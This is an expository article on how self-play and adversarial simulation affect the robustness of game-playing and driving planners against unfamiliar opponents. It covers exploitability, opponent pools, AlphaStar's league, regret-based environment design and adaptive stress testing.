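# Out-of-distribution robustness of autonomous planning systems facing adversarial opponents

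## Planners, opponents and unforeseen situations

An autonomous planner is a system that chooses its own actions to reach a goal several steps ahead, such as winning a board game or crossing a city by car. Engineers often train planners in simulation, where practice is inexpensive and crashes do no damage. In self-play, the planner trains against current or earlier copies of itself. In adversarial simulation, a search program or a second agent looks for situations that the planner handles badly. After training, the planner has to act among people and machines that were not in the simulation, and some of them may try to make it fail. Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability to keep performing well in situations that were absent from training, or too rare there for the planner to learn.

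### Two planners

Most modern planners contain a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the planner observes to an action. Planners differ in how much computation they add to the policy.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to grow a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly follows a promising line from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, and adjusts its estimate of every move along the line. The number of visits measures how much the program searches before a move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that KataGo's network from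 the end of 2023 plays at a superhuman level from 64 visits a move, and includes tests at 65,536. The same network also supplies the opponent's replies inside the tree, so KataGo looks ahead on the assumption that the other side plays roughly as KataGo would.

The second example does no search. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy of about three million parameters. It receives the road layout, the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and it picks one of twelve combinations of braking, accelerating and turning adjustments. During training it makes a new choice every 0.3 seconds. It still counts as a planner because training rewards the long-term result of each choice. When the researchers placed an obstruction 156 metres down the road, the car took a different route to its goal.

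Both systems depend on a network to evaluate positions. Search lets KataGo correct some of the network's errors, but it still relies on the network to evaluate any line that does not reach the end of the game. If the network is wrong about a whole family of positions, extra visits may only produce more wrong evaluations.

### Why a new opponent means new situations

Go fits a standard model, the two-player zero-sum stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in a 1953 paper. The game moves through a sequence of states. A state holds everything that affects what can happen next. In Go, this includes the stones on the board, whose turn it is, and the earlier positions that the rules forbid the players to repeat. In each state the players act, and their actions determine the probabilities of the next state and the payoff to each player. "Zero-sum" means that whatever one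 player wins, the other loses. Go is a simple case because the players alternate, chance plays no part, and the only payoff comes at the end.

Driving is what game theorists call a general-sum game, because drivers' interests are only partly opposed. Two drivers who want the same gap in traffic compete for it, but both want to avoid a crash. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulate up to 150 road users at once, each with its own destination and unable to observe the others' goals. Each driver earns reward for reaching waypoints and loses it for collisions, leaving the road or crossing a stop line at a red light, and the weights on these terms vary from driver to driver.

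In either game, the planner's experience depends on who else is playing. Suppose the opponent's policy is fixed. The planner then faces an ordinary one-player problem in which the opponent is part of the environment, a result that Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states exactly. For two players, the chance of moving from state s to state s′ when the planner takes action a is

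P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ψ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where T stands for the rules of the game (or the physics of the road), and ψ(b | s) is the probability that the opponent chooses action b in state s. The share of games that are in each state at step t, written d_t, then follows from one step to the next:

d_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s d_t(s) · Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here π is the planner's own policy. The distribution of states therefore depends on π directly and on the opponent's policy ψ through P. Suppose an opponent used to answer a certain opening with an odd move once in a thousand games and now does so every time. The positions after that move become a thousand times more common, although T has not changed.

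Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, isolated this effect by keeping the physics, rewards and starting states fixed and varying only the other agent's behaviour. They tested their model on a pursuit-evasion game with an adjustable defender. They used data from the old defender to correct a policy for the new one, and the corrected policy immediately scored better than the uncorrected one. The old policy therefore scored lower than it could have against the new defender, even though every rule it had learned still held.

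The problem also arises inside training procedures. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a method in which agents train against one set of partners and face another set in evaluation. That change alone can easily put a policy out of distribution, so the method mixes in a small amount of play with the later partners. This works when the later partners are available during training, which unfamiliar adversaries are not.

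The planner's own policy also shifts the distribution of situations it encounters. A driver who learns to keep a safe distance gets less and less practice at recovering from near-collisions, and may recover badly when another driver causes one.

A planner's robustness to other kinds of change is weak evidence that it will be robust to new opponents. A driving policy that copes with noisy sensors, for example, may not cope with unfamiliar drivers. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five components that can change between training and use: the starting states, the observations, the way the system carries out its chosen actions, the transitions between states, and the rewards. For the planner, a new opponent changes the transitions. In the paper's experiments with three learning algorithms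 in a simple grid world, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component had changed.

### Three ways to be unprepared

A planner can be unprepared for a situation that its simulator allows if the policies used in training had no reason to produce it, or produced it too rarely for the network to learn from. Self-play is prone to this problem. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program whose only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning may explore too little, and may learn a way of judging positions that works when it plays itself but fails elsewhere. After ruling out one alternative by experiment, they consider this the most likely remaining explanation for a weakness that several Go programs share.

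However, a planner may not learn to handle a situation even if it has encountered it in training. Go programs share a weakness in judging cyclic groups, which are chains of stones that close into a ring. Amateur players easily learn to judge these groups, but the programs still misjudge some of them after training on numerous examples, and attackers have used this to beat programs far stronger than any human. A network can learn the examples it has seen and still fail on variants that a person would regard as the same thing. More training of the same sort may do little to fix this failure of generalisation.

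The driving simulator of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cannot represent some situations. It detects collisions but does not simulate their physical effects, so no car in it ever has to avoid another that is spinning across the road after an impact. It also largely leaves out perception. The policy receives the positions of other vehicles as numbers, with some noise, not camera images in which glare could hide a truck. Neither event would occur in this simulator, however long the policy drove, unless an engineer recognized that it mattered and added it to the simulator.

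Coverage is the share of relevant situations that training or testing has included. It can reveal only gaps left by situations that were listed but never visited. A cyclic group that the program has seen many times and still misreads counts as covered. The spinning car is not on the list of relevant situations, so leaving it out does not lower the score. A system with high coverage can therefore still fail often, either by misreading familiar situations or by meeting ones that nobody listed.

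Whether a position is "new" depends on how finely one divides positions into kinds. In Go, almost every position after the opening is literally new, so the important question is whether the planner's training carries over to it.

### Best responses and exploitability

Game theorists measure how much harm an opponent can do to a fixed strategy by finding the best response, the strategy that does best against it. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth one point and a loss minus one, and a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose an average of 0.25 points a game.

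If both players instead choose each option a third of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same average result, called the value of the game, which is zero for rock-paper-scissors. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value on average against any opponent.

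Exploitability is the gap between the value of the game and what a strategy earns against its best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the gap as

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

with v* for the value of the game and b(π) for the best response to π. For the player who favours rock, δ is 0 − (−0.25), or 0.25 points a game. For the player who mixes evenly it is zero.

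Self-play scores do not reveal a policy's exploitability, and a highly exploitable policy can score well. Two players who both favour rock break even against each other, just as two perfect players would. Garrido-Merchán works through a slightly larger game, in which play alternates between two payoff tables and later points count for less. One fixed pair of policies earns the first player 6.71 points, although the value of the game is only 4.74. The surplus comes from the second player's mistakes. If the second player switched to a best response, the first player would earn −1.26, which is 6.00 below the game's value. That gap is the exploitability of the first player's policy.

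Matches against strong outside opponents can also understate how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard learning algorithm on Leduc poker, a small version of poker. The agent lost about 0.72 points a game to a program that plays close to the equilibrium, but it would have lost 2.39 a game, averaged over the two seats, to an exact best response. By the second measure, it was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random. The near-equilibrium program won less because its strategy protects it against any opponent and does not target this agent's mistakes.

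Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree. This is barely feasible for one simplified form of two-player poker, which has around 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has around 10^170. Researchers therefore train an attacking policy, called an adversary, against a frozen copy of the planner. The adversary's winnings give a lower bound on the planner's exploitability. An adversary may fail because the planner is sound or because the attack is poor, and researchers cannot tell which from the result alone.

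Exploitability is also a very crude measure of quality. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win. This second measure may be more useful to anyone deploying a planner, since real attackers have limited resources.

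The theory gives weaker guarantees for driving. In the game of chicken with Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does; if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The game has two equilibria without randomness, and a different driver swerves in each. If two drivers have learned to go straight from different equilibria, both play an equilibrium strategy, but they crash. Combining strategies from different equilibria is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game, self-play can reach an equilibrium and still produce a planner that fails when it meets a non-hostile agent it didn't train with.

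A worst-case analysis of driving is useful only if it limits what a hostile driver can do. Without a limit, the worst case is a driver who rams the car at speed, and no policy does well against that. The results will depend heavily on where the limit is set.

The most important opponent is an adaptive one, who observes or queries the planner and then chooses how to behave to make it fail. Training might remove nearly all of a planner's weaknesses and leave it just as exploitable, because the opponent only has to find and bring about one sequence of moves that defeats it. The effect of training on robustness therefore depends on both whether training against copies or simulated adversaries reduces the set of situations the planner mishandles and whether an opponent can still bring about the ones that remain.

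## Which situations self-play produces and which it leaves out

Training can remove a weakness only if the situations that reveal it come up in training. In self-play, the planner plays both sides, so its choices largely determine which situations come up.

### The self-play loop

The standard loop comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi without human games. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) divides it into a playing phase and a learning phase. In more detail:

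1. The current network plays both sides of many games. Before each move, the tree search counts its visits to each candidate move, and the program draws its move from those counts.
2. The program stores each position with its visit counts and the final result of the game.
3. A training step samples stored positions and adjusts the network. Its move probabilities shift toward the visit counts, and its estimate of the winner shifts toward the actual result.
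4. The updated network takes over both sides, and the loop starts again.

A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the moves are. If a move received N visits, the program plays it with probability proportional to N^(1/τ). Suppose three moves received 800, 150 and 50 visits. At τ = 1 the program plays them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and at τ = 0.5 about 96%, 3% and 0.4%. A higher temperature gives more varied games and more bad moves.

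Early in training, self-play exposes the planner to a wide range of positions because unskilled play is varied. When one side discovers an attack, the other starts losing to it, so positions that call for a defence become common when the network needs to learn that defence. The opponent also stays at the learner's level, which keeps most games instructive.

Later, self-play produces a narrower range of situations. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, play sets of 100 games against itself with 1,000 visits a move. At a low temperature, it played only about one decisive game for every twenty draws. Joshi describes these games as strong but very similar, with both sides quickly trading pieces and heading for a draw. A higher temperature produced more decisive games than draws, but the play was weaker.

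One of Joshi's chess positions shows how narrowing can leave an error uncorrected. The position is balanced on a scale from −1 (Black wins) to 1 (White wins). White can push a pawn, and the network rates the resulting position at 0.004, which is practically even, but its true value is about −0.82, close to lost for White. An ordinary search reveals the problem, and the program chooses a quiet rook move instead. Since both copies avoid the pawn push, the position after it drops out of the training games, and the network's estimate stays wrong. This does little harm while the position is one move away and the search can visit it many times. If a similar position lies at the far end of the search tree, however, the program may have only the network's first estimate to rely on.

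Errors can also survive in positions that the copies do play. If a player is losing but the opposing copy misses the winning reply, the player may go on to win, and the network then learns from the stored result that the losing position was good. An opponent with different blind spots might have found the winning reply. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) checked self-play games against perfect solutions and found evidence of training targets corrupted in this way.

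Developers can expose a program to more situations in self-play by changing where games start. KataGo begins some games after several random moves, or from slightly altered positions out of earlier games. AlphaZero randomises only the first few moves of each game, so it sees little variety later in the game. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) counted the distinct positions that AlphaZero visited at each depth in Connect Four and in Go on a small board. A variant called Go-Exploit, which starts games from an archive of earlier positions, explored more of the game and predicted results more accurately. But the archive holds only positions that the program has played or searched, so the extra variety stays close to its own style of play.

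Joshi's method looks for misjudged positions. During search, the program fixes the opponent's mix of replies after a few visits (five in the main experiment) but continues to refine its own moves. It therefore steers toward positions where an opponent that searches only briefly makes mistakes, including the one after the pawn push. Joshi suggests that training on these games could make programs harder to attack, but did not test this by training a network on them.

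### Cycling and forgetting

Training against the latest copy relies on the assumption, stated in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), that a policy that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones. This assumption fails in any game where strategies can beat one another in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that faces a rock player switches to paper, the next version switches to scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the learner makes no overall progress.

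Larger games show the same effect in a milder form. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing training opponents for AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft II. They measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training. Agents that trained only against the latest copy scored 46%, while agents that trained against older copies, with or without the latest one, scored about 70%. However, latest-copy training came a close second when agents were rated against a set of test opponents, so an ordinary rating would not have revealed most of the problem.

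In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed forgetting in simulated drones, where a pursuer tries to keep an evader in its field of view and the evader tries to escape it. They saved the evader after 10,000 training updates and tested later pursuers against it. In one run, the pursuer that had also trained for 10,000 updates kept this evader in view 73% of the time, while the final pursuer, after about 30,000 updates, did so only 54% of the time. In a second run, the figure fell from 71% to 43%. The final pursuers kept their current opponents in view 91% and 79% of the time, so testing only the latest pair would not have revealed the decline.

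The planner may therefore be unprepared for situations it once handled well. A count of every situation visited during training will overstate how many the final policy can still handle.

### Choosing the training opponents

The simplest remedy is to keep a pool of the learner's old copies and play against them. The method in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) draws one opponent from the pool at the start of each game and keeps it until the game ends. It picks the latest copy with probability p and otherwise chooses uniformly among the older ones. Playing against older copies exposes the learner to strategies it might otherwise forget.

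Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is the mathematical version of this idea. Each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update as

π_{k+1} = k/(k+1) · π_k + 1/(k+1) · BR(π̄_k)

where π_k is the player's average strategy after k rounds and BR(π̄_k) is the best response to the opponent's average. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with rock. The best response is paper, so after two rounds each average is half rock and half paper. Paper is still the best response, and after three rounds the average is one third rock and two thirds paper. At that point scissors earns as much as paper, and it soon becomes the better choice. The best response continues to rotate, in longer and longer runs, while the average approaches a third of each option, which is the equilibrium.

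This convergence holds for the average strategy in two-player zero-sum games. The newest best response may still be to play scissors every time, and an opponent who notices will win every game. To get the benefit, a developer has to deploy the average, either by picking one of the past policies at random for each game or by training another network to imitate the mixture. Training a single network against a pool of old copies doesn't by itself produce an equilibrium.

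Uniform sampling also wastes games on old copies that the learner already beats easily. Prioritised sampling weights each copy by the learner's results against it. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, uses the current copy for 80% of games and divides the rest among saved copies with weights

w_i ∝ (1 − p_i)^(1/2)

where p_i is the learner's win rate against copy i. If the learner wins 99%, 75% and 36% of its games against three old copies, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The copies then receive about 7%, 36% and 57% of the games set aside for the pool. Another common weight is p(1 − p), which favours evenly matched opponents. It avoids spending games on opponents so strong that the learner almost always loses and gets little useful feedback.

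### Leagues and exploiters

All these methods choose among opponents that were trying to win in general. AlphaStar's designers added opponents whose job was to expose weaknesses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares them to a friend who practises one particular strategy to help a player improve. The league had three kinds of learner:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, trained to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against a prioritised sample of all past players. The remaining 15% went to past exploiters and to old main agents that they could no longer beat.
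- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to its starting network.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

In a simplified version of the experiment, Vinyals and colleagues rated the main agents against separate test opponents. The main agents' rating was 1,540 when the league contained only main agents, 1,693 with main exploiters added and 1,824 with both kinds of exploiter. The full league ran for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. Its final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

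Much of the league's variety came from people. Every agent began by learning to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games, and training penalised it for drifting too far from that play. In the simplified experiment, removing all human data lowered the rating from 1,540 to 149. Even with a large amount of computing power, self-play alone did not find most of the useful strategies.

The public matches were also a limited test of robustness. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it and plan against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

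### Policy-space response oracles

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed that several of these methods are versions of one algorithm, policy-space response oracles. The algorithm keeps a list of policies for each player and a table of the average result for every pairing. It uses the table to decide how often an opponent should play each policy on the list. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy against opponents drawn at those frequencies. The algorithm adds the new policy to the list, fills in the missing results and repeats.

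Suppose the list for rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock, and the mixture is always an equilibrium of the table so far. The first mixture is all rock, and the best response is paper. Once paper is on the list, it is the better choice against both rock and paper, so the second mixture is all paper and the best response is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is a third of each. No response earns more than zero against that mixture, so the algorithm stops.

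Older methods use other rules for choosing the mixture. One puts all the weight on the newest policy, so in rock-paper-scissors the learner cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back. Another, fictitious play, gives every past policy equal weight.

The example also shows how much computation the method can require, because it had to list every strategy in the game before it could stop. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria in many larger games use only a small share of the available strategies, which would shorten the search. The table still grows quickly, since it has K^n entries when each of n players has K policies.

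Training can also narrow when a policy faces only the equilibrium mixture, because it gets no practice in parts of the game that the mixture never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy on the list a minimum probability in the mixture. This keeps weak and outdated opponents in training, but it cannot add a strategy that the list lacks.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium strategy keeps its guaranteed average even against an adaptive opponent who fully knows the strategy. No amount of practice against sampled opponents can provide as strong a guarantee. Many training methods aim for equilibrium for this reason, although the guarantee covers less than it may seem to.

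The guarantee applies to the average result of the whole game, so a strategy can satisfy it while playing badly in some positions. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) notes that an equilibrium can prescribe anything in situations that never arise when both sides follow it. If an opponent makes a blunder worth ten points, for example, an equilibrium strategy may respond so badly that it gives nine of them back, because the opponent still gains nothing by blundering. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) compared equilibria that different algorithms found for the same small games. They all earned the same against a perfect opponent but differed, usually by modest amounts, against opponents who folded or called too often.

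Game theorists have proposed stricter kinds of equilibrium to fix this. One approach, used in *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022), makes players take every action with at least a small probability, as if their hands might slip, so the strategy has to respond sensibly to mistakes. Efficient algorithms exist for two-player zero-sum games when a computer can write out the full game tree, but Go's tree is too large for this.

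A more serious problem with approximate equilibria is that, in a large game, researchers don't know a policy's true exploitability. If it is 0.01, no opponent can gain more than 0.01 a game on average, however strange the positions it brings about. Researchers know only that the policy does well against the opponents they have trained. A mistake in a position that none of those opponents enters doesn't lower the policy's training results, but it can lose the game against someone who does enter that position. For example, Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups.

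The guarantee disappears when there are more than two players or when interests partly coincide. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) says that an equilibrium strategy then gives no assurance of performance. One reason is that other players can cooperate against the planner. In the Lemonade Stand Game, which *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) describes, three sellers on an island share 24 points a day, and each does better the farther it is from the others. If two of them set up on opposite sides of the island, they share 18 points, and the third gets 6 wherever it goes. Partly shared interests cause trouble even with two players, as the game of chicken showed, because each may follow a different equilibrium. Traffic involves many players with partly shared interests, so low exploitability in a two-player game is a poor guide to what self-play can guarantee there.

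### Three comparisons from 2026

Since theory cannot say which training opponents work best in practice, several researchers have compared them directly.

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained policies for a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Each policy trained on a laptop for 320,000 games. Patwa then tested it in 1,000 games against each of three simple programs: "Random", which moves at random, "Greedy", which plays its weakest legal cards, and "Smart", which has better rules. An even share of wins would be 25%. The table gives the win rates for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

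| Training opponents | Against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Pool of past copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart program only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against the current copy did best in every column, and did so again with a second learning algorithm. It even beat Smart more often than the policy trained only against Smart. Patwa attributes this to Smart always making the same choice in the same situation, which led games repeatedly through the same parts of the game tree. Old copies added variety, but the learner used some of its limited training on opponents it could already beat. Patwa expects that the pool of old copies might help robustness in longer training.

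These results are not conclusive, because each comes from a single training run and the gaps between the first two rows are about the size of the sampling error. In current-copy training, the policy also plays all four seats and learns from all of them, whereas against Smart it learns from only one. Some of the advantage of current-copy training may therefore come from having up to four times as many examples per game.

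In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) studied a two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens. Most of the agents first learned to imitate a set of teacher policies. All of the agents then played 1.25 million games against a pool of fixed opponents and saved copies of themselves. The copies gradually came to dominate the pool. The A-plus recipe chose from the fixed opponents alone at least 40% of the time, while recipe A lacked this rule but was otherwise identical.

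The rule helped against outside opponents. Two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, won 14.8% of their games against agents from recipe A but only 7.3% against agents from A-plus. A-plus also did best of all five recipes against a random player and a rule-based program. But in a playoff among the 20 strongest trained agents, its three entries finished 16th, 17th and 20th. Their average rank was 17.7, compared with 14.0 for recipe A's entries. Ananda Kumar suggests that agents that mostly play copies of themselves learn to beat strong players who think like them, whereas fixed opponents prepare an agent for unfamiliar styles.

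The language models are the best evidence for that explanation, since the random player and the rule-based program were already in A-plus's training pool. The experiment used one seed per recipe. The trade-off can also be avoided. The playoff champion, which came from a different recipe, won all 19 of its matches and beat the language models 92.2% of the time, statistically level with A-plus's best agents at 92.8%. Rankings among the trained agents were an unreliable guide to strength, since 15% of all possible groups of three among the top 20 formed a cycle like rock, paper and scissors.

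In the drone experiments, Tang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing opponents: the latest copy, a uniform sample of past copies, and a sample weighted toward copies that had beaten the learner. Each side received the same amount of training data under all three methods, and each method had two training runs. Latest-copy training produced the best pursuers and evaders on average against learned opponents. But its evaders did worst against a simple scripted pursuer, which kept them in view 12.3% of the time, compared with 6.1% and 5.3% for the other two groups. After 2,000 to 5,000 updates, the scripted pursuer had kept the latest-copy evaders in view only about 4% of the time, and continued training made them easier for it to follow.

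The best pursuer also depended on the evader. Latest-copy pursuers did best against latest-copy evaders, while prioritised pursuers did best against both groups of evaders that had trained on past copies. With only two runs per method, some of these differences could be due to chance.

Adding past copies of the learner as opponents mainly protects against forgetting, which mattered for the drone evaders and apparently less in Big 2, where training was short. Past copies supply few new situations because they only play as the learner once did. Opponents with different origins can take the learner into positions that its own history would not produce, which is a plausible reason for A-plus's results against the language models. Such opponents should be mixed with others, since training against Smart alone narrowed the range of games more than self-play did.

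None of the three studies trained an adversary against its finished policies. Their test opponents played as usual and did not search for weaknesses, so a training method that did well against all of them could still produce policies with a flaw that a determined attacker would find.

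## Searching for hard situations with a simulated adversary

In self-play, each copy is rewarded for doing well at the task, so it exposes the other's weaknesses only where that helps it win. In adversarial simulation, the second agent or search program is rewarded when the planner fails, so it need not be good at the task. For example, if a simulated pedestrian is rewarded for causing a collision, it gets full reward for walking into the side of a car, even though it hasn't crossed the road. The adversary can also control things that no player controls, such as friction, sensor noise or the layout of a maze. AlphaStar's main exploiters fall between the two approaches, since they still had to win at StarCraft.

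When a simulated adversary is rewarded for making the planner fail, its easiest strategy is often to make the task impossible, which teaches the planner nothing. Much of the design work in this field goes into preventing this.

### A limited budget of force

The simplest restriction is on the adversary's strength. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk, hop and swim while an adversary pushed them. On the hopping robot, for example, the adversary chose a force on the foot at every step. The game is zero-sum, so the objective is

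max_μ min_ν R(μ, ν)

where μ is the planner's policy, ν is the adversary's policy and R is the planner's expected total reward. Training alternates between the two. The planner learns while the adversary stays frozen, then the adversary learns while the planner stays frozen, and the cycle repeats. If the adversary never changed, the planner could learn to counter its particular pushes and little else.

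The method assumes that an error in a simulator acts like an unexpected force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot feels an extra force against its direction of motion. A robot that withstands the most damaging pushes should therefore cope with many simulator errors. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task and compared them with policies from ordinary training. When they changed the robots' mass or the friction, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward. In normal conditions, the best adversarially trained walking policy scored 5,854, against 5,418 for ordinary training, and the best hopping and swimming policies scored only about 1% lower than their counterparts.

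The adversarially trained policies also did better when the researchers froze them and trained a new adversary against each. However, the new adversaries were similar to those used in training, so this is weak evidence that the policies would withstand other kinds of attack.

The force budget determines how hard training is. With no force, the method reduces to ordinary training, and with too much, the adversary can always stop the robot. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can also learn faster than the planner, which leads to overly aggressive pushes and unstable training. The paper's solution is to score the adversary by the planner's total cost divided by the total squared size of the pushes. A push twice as hard then has to do four times as much damage to earn the same score, so the adversary gains less from brute force.

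Zero-sum training does not always make a planner more robust. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested frozen driving policies against new adversaries that disturbed their steering and acceleration. An ordinary policy had no collisions at first but quickly got worse as its adversary improved. Policies trained by Pinto and colleagues' zero-sum method earned about the same reward as the ordinary one. The most robust policy, whose failure rate stayed at zero, came from a version of fictitious play in which the adversary's reward was not simply the negative of the driver's.

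### Scoring scenarios by regret

Another approach is to reward the adversary only for failures that a better planner would have avoided. This reward is called regret, and it is the gap between the best achievable score in a scenario and the planner's score. The table compares regret with the simpler reward, the negative of the planner's score.

| Scenario | Best achievable score | Planner's score | Negative of planner's score | Regret |
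|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Solvable but failed | 10 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

An adversary with the simpler reward chooses the impossible scenario, because 0 is better than −2 or −10, but one that maximises regret chooses the third scenario, the only one of the three the planner can learn from.

The best achievable score is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it by training a second planner, the antagonist, on the same scenarios. Their method, PAIRED, rewards the adversary with

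Regret ≈ U_θ(π_A) − U_θ(π_P)

where U_θ is the score in scenario θ, π_A is the antagonist's policy and π_P is the planner's. If the task gives a bonus for speed, the antagonist scores higher in easier scenarios, so the adversary earns most from the easiest scenario that the planner still fails. As the planner improves, the adversary has to find harder ones.

Dennis and colleagues tested this on mazes. During training, the adversary placed the start, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time. After training, the planners faced mazes that a person had designed. On one, called Labyrinth, planners trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials. Planners whose adversary minimised their score succeeded in 10%, and planners trained on random layouts never did. On another maze the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Training against an adversary can prepare a planner for layouts that nobody put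 into training, although PAIRED's planners still failed most of the time on both mazes.

The researchers also trained a hopping robot while raising the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal to it. Once the two were equally strong, the score-minimising adversary kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable.

PAIRED depends heavily on the antagonist. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that the adversary cannot continue to train the planner if the antagonist stops improving. If the planner and antagonist both fail a solvable scenario, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible one. A weakness they share can therefore go unnoticed, much as it can between two copies in self-play.

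Training on the scenarios with the highest regret can stall the planner's progress even when regret is calculated exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two mazes that look identical to the planner but have the goal in opposite arms. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and choosing the wrong arm loses 1. The best policy for either maze earns 1, but a planner that cannot tell them apart averages zero over the pair, so its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. The adversary therefore keeps choosing these two mazes and ignores ordinary ones, where regret is at most 0.9 but the planner could still improve. Beukman and colleagues propose holding the planner's behaviour fixed in the highest-regret scenarios and then repeating the search among the rest.

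### The most probable path to failure

Adaptive stress testing restricts the adversary by probability. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the sequence of disturbances that solves

max Π_t p(x_t | s_t), subject to the sequence ending in a failure

Here x_t is the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement, s_t is the state of the simulation, and p is the probability of that disturbance under a model of the environment. The search program receives a fixed reward if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed a failure. At every earlier step it receives log p, so more probable sequences receive a higher reward.

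Suppose one route to a collision takes three unusual moves, each with probability 0.1. Another takes two ordinary moves, each with probability 0.9, and one very unusual move with probability 0.0001. The program reports the first route because its probability is 0.001, while the second route's is about 0.00008. Lee and colleagues include probability because failures are almost always possible. For instance, an oncoming driver can swerve into the car's lane too late for any planner to prevent the crash.

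The researchers used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close, and gave the results to the system's developers. The search did not need access to the system's internal state, since it controlled the simulation only through the seeds of its random number generator. Another version runs two systems in parallel to find cases where only one fails, which helps engineers check whether an update has introduced new faults. Neither version can show that a system has no failures left.

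### Finding the same failure again

A search for failures may return many examples of the same weakness. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians. Adaptive stress testing returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian came too close to a car that had stopped. The researchers then gave the search extra reward for failures whose trajectories differed from those it had already found. Of the next 25 failures, pedestrians caused 15. In four others the front car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed the first too closely. The original search had missed these last two types of failure, which point to possible faults in the cars' driving policy.

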